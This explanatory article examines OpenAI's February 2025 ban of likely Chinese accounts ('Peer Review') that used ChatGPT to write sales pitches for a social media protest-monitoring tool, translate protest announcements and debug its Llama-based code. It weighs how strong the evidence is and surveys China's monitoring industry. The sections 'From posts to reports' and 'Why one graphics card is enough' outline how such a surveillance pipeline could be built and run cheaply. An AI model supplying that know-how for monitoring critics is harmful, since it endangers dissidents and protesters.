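# OpenAI's February 2025 ban of accounts working on a Chinese protest-monitoring tool ("Peer Review")

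## What did OpenAI announce in February 2025?

On 21 February 2025, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a social media listening tool, which is software that collects posts and comments on chosen subjects and reports on them. They called the tool the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" (千阅境外舆情AI助手) and claimed to have used it to send the Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. OpenAI could not check this claim.

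The case comes first in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). OpenAI named the accounts and their activity "Peer Review" because the operators promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. The name does not refer to the tool itself, although Nover used it that way in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*. Besides using ChatGPT for their pitches, the operators had it look up politicians and think tanks, translate screenshots, write comments about dissidents and debug code.

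As far as OpenAI could see, the Qianyue assistant did not run on OpenAI's models. The model that appeared most often in its code was llama3.1:8b, a small version of the American company Meta's Llama, run through Ollama, which is free software for running such models on a local computer or server. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines without Meta being able to see what they do with it. OpenAI therefore saw people getting help with a product that would have run elsewhere, if it ran at all.

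### The threat reports

By February 2025, OpenAI had been publishing periodic threat reports, which describe accounts it has banned for malicious use, for a year. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), came out on 14 February 2024. It described five groups with ties to governments, two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian, whose accounts OpenAI had closed after working with Microsoft. The groups had mostly used its models for simple tasks such as translating, looking up public information and finding errors in code. OpenAI promised to keep informing the public about misuse by such groups "when warranted", so it decides which cases to publish.

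OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed on 30 May. It covered attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) came out on 9 October. The February 2025 edition consists of eight case studies. Besides Peer Review, they include fake job applicants with possible links to North Korea, a romance scam from Cambodia and a campaign around Ghana's presidential election. In the Peer Review study, as in most of the others, OpenAI described the actors, their behavior, what they had the model produce (the "completions") and what effect it had.

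OpenAI justifies this work by arguing that it sees things others miss. People who run covert operations tend to use a chatbot for many different jobs, from fixing code to writing posts, so one account's history can connect activities that a web host or a social network would only see separately. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that such users sometimes give the company "a glimpse of what they are doing in other parts of the internet". In the Peer Review case, The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025) reports that the researchers found the activity because someone working on the tool had used OpenAI's technology to debug its code. Nimmo told the newspaper that OpenAI had not uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before.

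The reports also serve a political purpose, which OpenAI acknowledges. The February announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tied the report to the company's campaign for "democratic AI", which includes keeping authoritarian regimes from using AI to amass power and control their citizens. The main source on Peer Review is therefore a company's account of its own enforcement, written with an interest in telling this kind of story, though that doesn't make the findings false.

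OpenAI has continued the series. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. In the February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), it observed that malicious activity is not always limited to one AI model, as it had already found with Peer Review.

### The other Chinese case

The February 2025 edition describes a second case with a likely Chinese origin, "Sponsored Discontent", in which ChatGPT accounts wrote two kinds of propaganda: short comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, and long anti-American articles in Spanish. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, apparently for money in at least some cases. By contrast, very little of what the Peer Review accounts produced seemed meant for publication.

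OpenAI reported no link between the two operations, but it described both in a single sentence of its executive summary, which probably contributed to some of the press conflating them. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* called both influence campaigns. The New York Times distinguished between them. Some months later, Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) did too. It described Peer Review as a surveillance operation and noted that the claim about sending reports to the security services came from the operation itself.

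### The rule, and what OpenAI left out

OpenAI bans accounts under its usage policies, which set out what people may do with its models. In the report, OpenAI says these policies prohibit using AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", including when states or anyone working for them do so to restrict people's freedoms and rights.

The rule's reference to governments matters here because many companies pay for bulk reading of public posts to learn what people write about their brands. If the operators' claims were true, the Qianyue assistant differed from those services because it worked for security services and watched people calling for demonstrations about human rights. OpenAI did not say which of the accounts' activities broke which part of the rule. Translating protest announcements comes close to monitoring in itself, while writing a sales pitch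 or fixing code assists surveillance that another company's model would carry out. OpenAI evidently counted that assistance as a breach too.

The February 2025 case rested on an older rule, which OpenAI has since reworded. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for 29 January 2025, about three weeks before the announcement, when the company clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws". OpenAI has rewritten the policies more than once since then. The version in force since 20 November 2026 no longer includes the phrase "communications surveillance". Users may not monitor or profile individuals' private or sensitive information without authorisation, and they must get OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. The approval requirement means OpenAI could ban a contractor for a foreign police force without judging whether the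 force suppresses anyone's rights.

Tong (2025), reporting for Reuters in *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many accounts it banned or over what period. This is true of Peer Review, though OpenAI did count five accounts in a case about Iran in the same edition. For Peer Review, OpenAI wrote only of "a set" and "a cluster", which included at least two accounts, since it attributed the debugging to a separate one. OpenAI also did not explain how the operators reached ChatGPT. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI noted that it does not allow access to its models from China and that the operators in that case had used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. It made no such finding public about Peer Review.

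OpenAI announced the bans on 21 February 2025 but has not published the date on which it made them. It later gave the case a separate web page, OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), which is dated 1 February 2025, though OpenAI says there that the case study first appeared in the February report. The 1 February date is most likely just a label for the month of the edition, since the page for another case, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), is dated 1 October although its report came out on 7 October.

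### A business with government clients

The tool's Chinese name contains the word *yuqing* (舆情), which is usually translated as "public opinion". In ChinaFile's *Message Control*, the literary scholar Perry Link defines it less neutrally, as what the masses, meaning the people the Party rules, express about things that bear on its rule. "Public opinion monitoring" is the standard Chinese term for tracking such expressions online and for the industry that sells this service to government and business.

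*Message Control*, which China Digital Times credits to Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, is the most useful guide to that industry. For it, ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, analysed some 3,100 procurement notices and related documents that central and local authorities issued between January 2007 and August 2020. Propaganda departments appeared most often among the buyers, followed by the police. Tax offices, courts, hospitals and universities were also buyers, mostly to find out what people were writing about them. The sellers included private firms such as Boryou Technology and Eefung Software, as well as companies owned by state media.

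Buyers typically wanted constant monitoring of a long list of sites, early warnings when something awkward turned up, and regular written reports. The police in Zherong, a county in Fujian province, asked for a system that would pick up new posts within a minute if possible and within three at most. Some agencies asked for staff as well as software, since people still had to judge what was politically sensitive. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the Beijing High People's Court already wanted an "artificial intelligence" module that would predict trends in public opinion from more than three years of past data.

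The Qianyue assistant looks like a familiar product when compared with these notices. Chinese agencies had for many years been paying others to collect posts, sort them by political subject and report to the authorities. If the pitches described a real product, the newer part was a language model that did the analysis and writing.

Most of this monitoring covers opinion within China, but ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* records that agencies at the national, provincial and sometimes even county level had also sought services that track opinion abroad. Beijing's customs service wanted foreign media covered in at least 60 languages. The committee that manages Tiananmen Square wanted a contractor to search overseas Chinese-language media, including "hostile overseas platforms", for sensitive information about the square. Such work is difficult for a Chinese company because China blocks many foreign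 sites and several buyers forbade contractors to bypass the block. ChinaFile found two agencies that required bidders to have technical facilities outside the country, and a provincial government that wanted foreign social media data sent back to China over a dedicated line. A firm that could deliver posts from X, Facebook and YouTube would therefore have had a service to sell to such agencies.

Procurement notices record what officials wanted to buy, not what contractors delivered or how well it worked. The collection also stops in 2020. In June 2026, OpenAI itself linked to the ChinaFile study when it described the operators of a different cluster of accounts as probably a team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It did not identify the operators of Peer Review in a comparable way.

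### Why protests abroad matter to the authorities

Chinese agencies can have a post deleted or bury it under friendlier ones within China, but officials have far fewer such means abroad. In ChinaFile's reading, the leadership sees critical opinion abroad as a danger that can spread to China. One of the few things officials can still do is find out early what critics abroad are planning.

Two groups of critics come up in the Peer Review case, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in China's far west. Groups that campaign for their rights hold protests in Western cities, and some of the screenshots that the operators gave to ChatGPT were announcements of such protests. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999 and that is still active abroad. Monitoring contracts covered it well before Peer Review. In 2018, a Chinese agency that identified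 itself only as "a certain work unit" asked for a system that would automatically step up monitoring around anniversaries related to Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Protest announcements, like anniversaries, help the authorities know in advance where and when to look.

American prosecutors allege that Chinese police have harassed critics abroad as well as monitoring them. On 17 April 2023 they announced charges against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group", which created thousands of fake social media accounts to harass Chinese democracy activists and other critics in the United States and elsewhere. Prosecutors say members sent death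 threats to one well-known critic and broke into a video meeting commemorating the Tiananmen massacre to threaten participants. A second complaint concerned the use of an American telecommunications company against dissidents. The two complaints named 40 police officers and two officials of China's internet regulator, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese security services track and harass US-based dissidents online*.

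These are allegations, and the 34 officers are presumed innocent. They were still at large, probably in China, when prosecutors announced the charges. The alleged conduct also differs from what the Peer Review operators described, because the officers supposedly ran the accounts themselves from a ministry building and did not rely on a contractor's software. The charges are evidence that Chinese police had a reason to want reports on critics abroad, but not that anyone in the police bought the Qianyue assistant.

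## What did the accounts do, and how was the tool meant to work?

The Peer Review operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, and OpenAI inferred from the volume and variety of the prompts that people typed them by hand. A monitoring tool connected to ChatGPT would probably have sent a steady stream of similar requests with social media posts attached. The operators instead used ChatGPT for research, translation, writing comments, and preparing sales material and code for the Qianyue assistant.

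### Research, translation and comments

For their research, the operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about American think tanks, and about politicians and officials in countries including Australia, Cambodia and the United States. These requests would be unremarkable on their own, and OpenAI compared them to the way people used search engines before chatbots.

The operators also gave ChatGPT screenshots of English-language documents to read, translate and analyse. Some announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities and may have been copied from social media. Others seemed to concern diplomacy and government in the Indo-Pacific. OpenAI lacked the evidence to tell whether the documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them. This matters more for the diplomatic documents, which could have been published, leaked or forged, than for the protest announcements,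 which organisers publish to attract people.

OpenAI did not report that the screenshots came from the Qianyue assistant. The operators may have been doing by hand what they wanted the software to do later.

The comments were short or medium in length and were about Chinese dissident organisations, particularly Falun Gong, and American policies and politics. The operators occasionally asked ChatGPT to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". OpenAI could not find any of these comments online.

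Chinese firms often sell comment-writing together with monitoring. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes an industry that will censor unwelcome posts for government clients or flood the discussion with other comments. Censorship is generally unavailable abroad, which leaves only commenting. One product she describes, the "Army Dog" system from the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, lets administrators assign tasks to commenters, hand out talking points and track the results. The "Thompson" comments would suit such a service, but since OpenAI found none of them posted, they could equally have been samples or tests.

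### What the pitches promised

The cluster's main activities included writing descriptions of the Qianyue assistant. According to these descriptions, the tool would take in posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. It would look for conversations about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the resulting "insights" to Chinese authorities.

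Besides describing what the tool could do, the operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that its insights had already reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in countries such as Germany, Britain and the United States. Language models sometimes embellish when asked for promotional text, but if ChatGPT only corrected these claims, the operators had come up with them themselves, whether or not they were true.

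The choice of recipients was ambitious. According to Ohlberg, most firms in the industry serve universities, hospitals and local government bodies, and only some try to sell to the military and intelligence services.

One of the firms in that subset is GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times reported on its leaked internal documents in August 2025. They include a pitch to officials that apparently dates from around 2020, since it mentions Hong Kong's national security law as a recent event. In the pitch, GoLaxy claimed to collect political, military, diplomatic and economic data from eight million sources and to pick out the popular and sensitive political events in each region every day. It also claimed that it could identify the people involved, and said it had singled out more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders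 connected with two events from among 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong.

The Qianyue pitches resemble GoLaxy's in their foreign sources and security clients, but OpenAI did not mention any feature for profiling individuals in the Qianyue assistant. The tool may have been simpler, or OpenAI may have left out such a feature when it summarised the pitches instead of publishing them.

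### The code and the account that worked on it

A separate account in the cluster used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared designed to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in this code, for both "analysis and generation", was llama3.1:8b, run through Ollama. The "8b" means that the model has 8 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Ollama's *Meta Llama 3.1* also lists versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, so the operator had chosen the smallest.

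Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* gives the model's release date as 23 July 2024, so the operator must have written or updated the relevant code after that date, at most seven months before OpenAI announced the bans. Earlier versions of the tool could have used another model, or none.

The same account also debugged code that seemed intended for malware analysis, taking malicious software apart to see how it works, which both defenders and attackers do. The operator also referred to other models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, and an unspecified model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. OpenAI does not specify whether these were for the Qianyue assistant, the malware work or something else.

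Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator, did not know why the operator had used so many models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," he said, according to Axios' *OpenAI disrupts Chinese influence campaigns* (2025), presumably meaning that no single company would see the whole operation. The reason may also have been more ordinary, since developers routinely try several models before settling on one, and a Chinese model may have handled Chinese text better.

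Finally, the account had ChatGPT write what looked like an end-of-year performance review. In it, the operator claimed to have produced phishing emails for unspecified clients in China. Such emails trick recipients into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The operator did not claim to have used AI for the phishing, and OpenAI found no evidence of it. A performance review suggests that the operator had a job with a manager, but people have an incentive to exaggerate in such reviews.

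ChatGPT's known contribution to the Qianyue assistant was text and debugging. OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had used the code. If the tool did monitor protests, it apparently used another company's model to read social media posts.

### From posts to reports

OpenAI published none of the code, so how the tool would have worked has to be inferred from the pitches and comparable systems. Software of this kind generally works in five steps.

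| Step | What the Qianyue assistant would have had to do | Use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Take in posts and comments from the six platforms | None |
| Filter | Drop whatever has nothing to do with Chinese political and social topics | Optional, as keywords do much of this |
| Classify | Find the calls to demonstrate among the remaining posts | Helpful |
| Summarise | Write a report on the selected posts, probably in Chinese | Central |
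| Send | Deliver the report to the authorities | None |

The "analysis" for which the code relied on Llama probably corresponds to classifying and perhaps filtering, and the "generation" to summarising.

The remaining steps are ordinary programming. *CognitiveSky* (2025) describes a research system that monitors the social network Bluesky from a small rented server. It filters a live stream of new public posts by a list of English keywords and saves the matches to a database every five seconds or whenever 200 have accumulated. There are also ready-made packages, such as *思通舆情* (Sitong Yuqing), a free Chinese public opinion monitoring system that users can install on their own machines. It sends alerts when posts meet conditions the user has set and produces daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly reports at a click. The Qianyue developers could have built on something similar, but there is no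 evidence that they did. Their hardest task may have been collecting posts from behind China's block on foreign sites, and OpenAI did not explain how the tool would access them.

Keywords start to fail when the task is to classify posts. A post containing the words "protest" and "embassy" might invite people to come on Saturday, report on last week's march or complain about the traffic. Pera and Aiello (2025), in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, tested several methods on a closely related problem. They labelled 809 comments from Reddit communities devoted to activism and rights according to whether the writer discussed a problem, called on others to act, intended to act or had already acted. They measured how well each method reproduced these labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a method misses relevant comments and when it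 flags irrelevant ones.

A list of activist vocabulary scored 0.48 at detecting whether a comment expressed any such participation. Llama 3 8B, the direct predecessor of the model in the Qianyue code, scored 0.77 without any training for the task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the word list, because Pera and Aiello had already used it to select the comments. Calls to action were harder to recognise. Even the best version of Llama, which they had trained further on labelled examples, scored only 0.64, and that figure is imprecise because the test set contained just 39 such calls. A tool with similar accuracy would miss many protest announcements and raise many false alarms, so someone would still have to check its findings.

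In their study, the untrained Llama model took 0.67 seconds per comment on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2017, or about 129,000 comments a day. A much smaller specialised classifier took 0.007 seconds and did almost as well at the basic task, with a score of 0.71. The Qianyue assistant thus did not strictly need a large language model to sort posts, but such a model is more convenient. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) explains that users can describe in ordinary language what they want to extract, whereas a specialised classifier needs labelled examples first.

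Summarising is the step that depends most on a language model, and it takes little to set up. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes the instructions given to its model. One asks for an analytical report to support the police, ambulance crews and firefighters in a given city over a given period, based on a batch of posts and with numbered references to the originals. A contractor could adapt this by replacing the disaster with a demonstration and the emergency services with an embassy. *PolicyPulse* (2025) describes software for policy researchers that divides the work into stages. A model picks out quotations on a theme, groups them into subtopics and combines the results into a report.

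Ohlberg notes that Chinese firms have a limited supply of skilled people with good foreign languages and are now building models such as DeepSeek's R1 into their products. A model that reads English posts and summarizes them in Chinese reduces the need for such staff.

Llama 3.1 was not an obvious choice for writing in Chinese, which is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported. Meta trained the model on other languages too, but considers their use outside the model's intended scope unless developers adapt it for them. The 8B version can still handle Chinese to some extent. *Using LLMs to Infer Non-Binary COVID-19 Sentiments of Chinese Micro-bloggers* (2025) reports an F1 score of about 0.77 when the model sorted 199 Chinese posts into positive, negative, neutral and sarcastic. That task tested reading, and writing a report that an official would accept is harder.

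A fluent summary can also contain claims that nobody posted. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes a June 2024 article by Chinese military and civilian researchers who had adapted an earlier Llama model for intelligence work with public sources. The researchers warned that existing language models produced too much made-up information to be used directly in such work.

### Why one graphics card is enough

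A model runs fastest when all its parameters fit into the memory of a graphics card. The calculation is simple, and Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) works through it for a larger Llama model. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes up 2 bytes. Eight billion parameters therefore need

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB.

Users can compress the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte each, at some cost in accuracy. The model then needs

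8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB.

Real requirements are a little higher. The computer maker Lenovo recommends adding 20 per cent for other data, for totals of about 19 GB and 4.8 GB. The model's 4-bit files on Ollama's site are between 4.7 and 5.1 GB.

The card also needs memory for the text the model is processing, which is split into tokens (words or parts of words). APXML's *Llama 3.1 8B* puts this at 128 KB per token, or 1 GB for about 8,000 tokens, enough for perhaps a hundred short posts. With the compressed model and its supporting software, the total is 7.2 GB, which fits on an RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB. The model can in principle process about 128,000 tokens at once, but the text alone would then take up some 16 GB. On a single ordinary card, the Qianyue assistant would have had to process posts in batches and then combine the partial summaries.

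Cost may explain why the operator picked such a small model. *PolicyPulse* puts the price of a report on 10,000 posts at $150 to $300, so at that rate a million posts would cost $15,000 to $30,000. Cost is a weaker reason for running the model locally, because other companies rent out access to Llama 3.1 8B cheaply. APXML lists a price of two cents per million input tokens, so reading a million posts of 100 tokens each would cost about two dollars.

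Privacy is a more plausible reason. Ollama's *Llama 3* gives developers an example in which a program sends its request to "localhost", the computer's name for itself. With that setup, the posts, instructions and finished reports could all have stayed on the operators' own machine until someone sent the reports on.

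## How strong is the evidence that the tool existed and served Chinese authorities?

There is good evidence that the Peer Review operators were in China and had code for the Qianyue assistant, but little that the code became a working product. Only the operators' own promotional text supports the claim that Chinese authorities received reports.

### Origin in China

OpenAI judged that the accounts "likely originated in China" because the operators kept mainland Chinese business hours and wrote their prompts in Chinese, and because of unspecified "other findings". The two published signs are weak evidence on their own, since Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore share Beijing's time and many people there write Chinese. The tool's name is in simplified characters, which makes Taiwan and Hong Kong slightly less likely because they mostly use traditional ones. In a February 2026 case, OpenAI used the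 same distinction to infer that the staff of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy were really in mainland China.

The attribution therefore probably depends largely on the "other findings". Outsiders cannot assess these, which may include technical data such as network addresses or registration details. Companies often withhold such data so that operators don't learn how to avoid detection. But OpenAI does not seem to attribute accounts on language and working hours alone. In an October 2025 case, the operators wrote in Korean, kept East Asian hours and behaved much like a group that the security company Trellix had described, but Nimmo and colleagues still declined to attribute the accounts to North Korea.

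The phrase "likely originated in China" also doesn't identify who employed the operators. OpenAI was more specific in some later cases, such as when it linked an account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In the Peer Review case, it believed several people may have shared one account. Together with the performance review, this suggests an organised workplace, which could be a private company as easily as a government office.

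### A working tool

The best evidence for the tool is the code that one account debugged, since someone had evidently moved beyond planning and promoting it to building it. But developers also debug unfinished prototypes, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had deployed this code. The references to Llama show which model the developer meant to use, but not that it ever analysed a post.

OpenAI's later descriptions of the case do not imply that the tool was finished. The company called the case "AI-assisted surveillance planning" in the title of a separate web page. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues said the activity was aimed at "designing" a listening tool that the operators claimed was for the Chinese security forces. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote of users "seeking to use" open-weight models to monitor social media.

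### Delivery to the authorities

The claim that embassies and intelligence agents had received the operators' insights has the weakest support. OpenAI saw this claim in text that the operators wanted proofread, and did not report any contract, message to an embassy or reply from a client.

Sellers have good reasons to exaggerate who uses their product. Claiming an intelligence service as a client makes a product look proven and politically trustworthy, and a county government considering buying it could hardly check. Ohlberg notes that Chinese military and intelligence units typically do not disclose detailed procurement information. But falsely naming state security as a client is probably risky in China, and if the pitches were meant for the security services themselves, the readers would have known whether they had received any reports. OpenAI did not say who the intended readers were.

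The leaked documents of GoLaxy, the Beijing company with a comparable product, show how much such claims can vary within one company. In one script, the presenter tells officials that the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and other state bodies already use parts of the company's propaganda system. In another, written around the same time for a visit by leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the presenter mentions no such users. He says the team has taken only the first step of a long march, has had no dedicated state funding, and hopes to work more closely with the ministry.

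The two scripts also differ on the participants and opinion leaders GoLaxy claimed to have singled out. In the first script, they come from millions of Twitter users and are connected with two events. In the second, the same number of people all come from 180,000 Hong Kong users and are connected with one event. The second script is more modest but not necessarily more candid, since it ends with a request for more resources.

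The Qianyue operators' claim that they had delivered "insights" could be true even without a working tool. They were already using ChatGPT to translate announcements of Uyghur protests, and someone could have emailed such translations to an embassy. Proof that an embassy had received reports would therefore not prove that the tool had produced them.

### How the claims grew in later accounts

Several accounts of the case present the operators' claims as findings. The New York Times opened its article by saying that OpenAI had found evidence that "a Chinese security operation" had built the tool. OpenAI had written only that the operators, who were probably in China, claimed to have supplied the security services. The newspaper also described the tool's targets as "anti-Chinese posts", but people can criticise the Chinese government's treatment of Uyghurs, for example, without being anti-Chinese.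 The pitches described the targets as posts about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to demonstrate about human rights.

The phrase spread to other sites. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct, reposted the article under a headline that also used "security operation". The Ukrainian site Mezha, citing the Times, wrote of a "Chinese government operation". Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code* more carefully described a program that "those documents suggest" was for monitoring.

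The errors are more serious in databases, because researchers may count their entries without reading the sources. *Incident 939* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, names "Chinese state security researchers" among the alleged developers and the Chinese Communist Party among those who allegedly deployed the system. OpenAI identified neither. The entry also lists "Peer Review" as an AI system, much as Nover took it for the name of the tool. Its list of those harmed includes Cai Xia and social media users in Latin America, who belong to the separate "Sponsored Discontent" case. The database marks all of these roles as "alleged", although nobody had alleged some of them.

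The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to classify them. One of the explanations in the OECD's *OpenAI Cracks Down on Malicious AI-Driven Influence Operations* describes the tool as "actively used to monitor and suppress dissent". On that basis, the system classified the article as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, instead of a hazard, meaning that harm could occur. "Hazard" fits what OpenAI established about the Qianyue assistant better. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

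The OECD page links to dozens of articles and the AI Incident Database to six, but the articles rest on the same disclosure by OpenAI, so they don't corroborate it independently. Reporters could add comments from Nimmo, but he works for OpenAI, so his comments aren't independent evidence either.

### Cases in which OpenAI could check more

OpenAI has sometimes been able to compare what operators wrote about themselves with what they did online, including in three cases in its June 2025 report.

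In the first, "Sneer Review", accounts that probably originated in China produced comments for TikTok, X and other sites. They also wrote a performance review that described how to set up and run the operation. Nimmo and colleagues found that the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched the review. For one TikTok video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, the researchers saw the operators generate 220 comments and found 199 under the video. One user also claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but the researchers could not verify this.

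The second case, "High Five", came from the Philippines, and OpenAI connected it to a marketing company called Comm&Sense. The operators wrote pitches saying they had created five TikTok channels to promote President Marcos's agenda, and the investigators found all five channels.

The third case, "VAGue Focus", is the closest to Peer Review because it probably originated in China and involved marketing claims about intelligence work. The operators claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to find influential people on social media, and to run fake campaigns to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI did find accounts approaching researchers in this way, but the visible operation had only nine X accounts and one website. An NPR story reported that the claims "lined up with" the online activity but did not mention how small that activity was.

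These cases suggest that operators' documents often describe something real, and that sales material may make it sound larger. But the sample is small, and OpenAI selects which cases to publish. The February 2026 edition also includes a counterexample. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, and the most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

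The same edition contains the best-documented Chinese case. The user associated with law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what he or she called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party and foreign politicians. OpenAI matched several details to public material:

- The user reported launching a rare Japanese hashtag against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. OpenAI found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, when the user said the campaign was under way.
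- The user described a website that published dissidents' personal information as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same unusual phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024.
- The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were circulating, and OpenAI found one on X from the same month.

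The reports also contain unflattering figures. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. Sales material would be unlikely to include such figures, so they make the reports more credible, although OpenAI could not prove or disprove everything in them.

All of these checks worked because the operators had published something. Monitoring involves reading posts, which leaves no public trace, so the lack of public traces of the Qianyue assistant is weak evidence against it. Even in the February 2026 case, OpenAI could not confirm the claim most similar to the Qianyue pitches, that teams in the user's province had experimented with locally run models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 as part of work that included monitoring and profiling. X or Meta might find signs of mass collection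 in their own records, but OpenAI reported no such finding from either company.

### Similar tools in OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI has since described three more plans for monitoring systems, two in October 2025 and one in June 2026.

| System | What it was meant to do | What the user wanted from ChatGPT | Link to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media "probe" (2025) | Scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for supposedly extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content | Promotional material and project plans | The user said it was for a government client |
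| "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" (2025) | Compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by certain people | A proposal | The user was probably connected to a government entity |
| Unnamed system in the "Tech and Tariffs" case (2026) | Collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send alerts | A concept for the system | The users wrote like people associated with the police |

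The probe is the closest match, sharing five of its six platforms with the Qianyue assistant, which had Telegram instead of TikTok. But these are obvious platforms to choose, and OpenAI did not connect the two. The Uyghur proposal concerned physical movement, and its author did not define who counted as "high-risk".

ChatGPT's contribution was limited in each case. The user behind the probe did not use ChatGPT to monitor anyone, and the user behind the Uyghur proposal did not ask for help building the system. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, according to OpenAI, the model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for how to collect it. That advice would have been little help to a competent developer. OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government entity had used either of the 2025 systems, or establish which institution the "Tech and Tariffs"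 operators belonged to.

OpenAI has itself overstated one of these cases. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues attributed the Uyghur proposal to one user "likely connected to a government entity" and stressed that such use appeared to be individual, not institutional. OpenAI dropped this qualification in the conclusion of its June 2026 report, writing that "Chinese government entities" had asked ChatGPT to help draft the proposal. Newspapers had done the same when they summarised Peer Review.

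People in China repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with plans of this kind, but their requests do not show that any of the systems worked. All the evidence for the systems comes from OpenAI.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Independent evidence that Chinese firms sell such systems is much stronger. Writing for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg describes a large and competitive market, drawing on company websites, procurement records and the GoLaxy documents. The market grew after a central directive in 2016 made government units at all levels responsible for responding promptly to public opinion incidents. A growing number of authorities, even in small cities with little international exposure, also want Western social media monitored.

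Some vendors also say openly that they serve the security services. Beijing TRS Information Technology, for example, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers. This is again a company's own statement, and the company does not say what the ministry bought. But it means that a private firm with an intelligence client would not be unusual.

Leaked documents had also suggested, years earlier, that three Chinese companies monitored social media worldwide. *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms* (Thorne, 2020) discussed these documents, which were reportedly hacked from the companies.

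The GoLaxy files include technical documents as well as pitches. A specification from March 2024 describes a "QB" monitoring system, which probably stands for *qingbao*, or intelligence. Users would follow chosen topics across sources inside and outside China and download reports. A design for another system has database fields for the real name, email address, birthday and location of each "target account". These documents are better evidence than the pitches of what the company was trying to build, because engineers have less reason than salespeople to impress anyone. They are still plans, however, and do not show that anyone collected this data.

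A week after OpenAI's announcement, GoLaxy launched a public opinion system that used DeepSeek's model. According to *中科天玑携Deepseek发布全要素AI舆情系统*, a promotional article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the system had traced a consumer dispute through more than 100 points on video platforms, shopping sites and foreign social media. It had also supposedly predicted trouble over urban redevelopment from a rise in noise complaints and in posts about group purchases of building materials. Tracing a dispute this way is plausible for such a product, but the claimed prediction sounds more like advertising.

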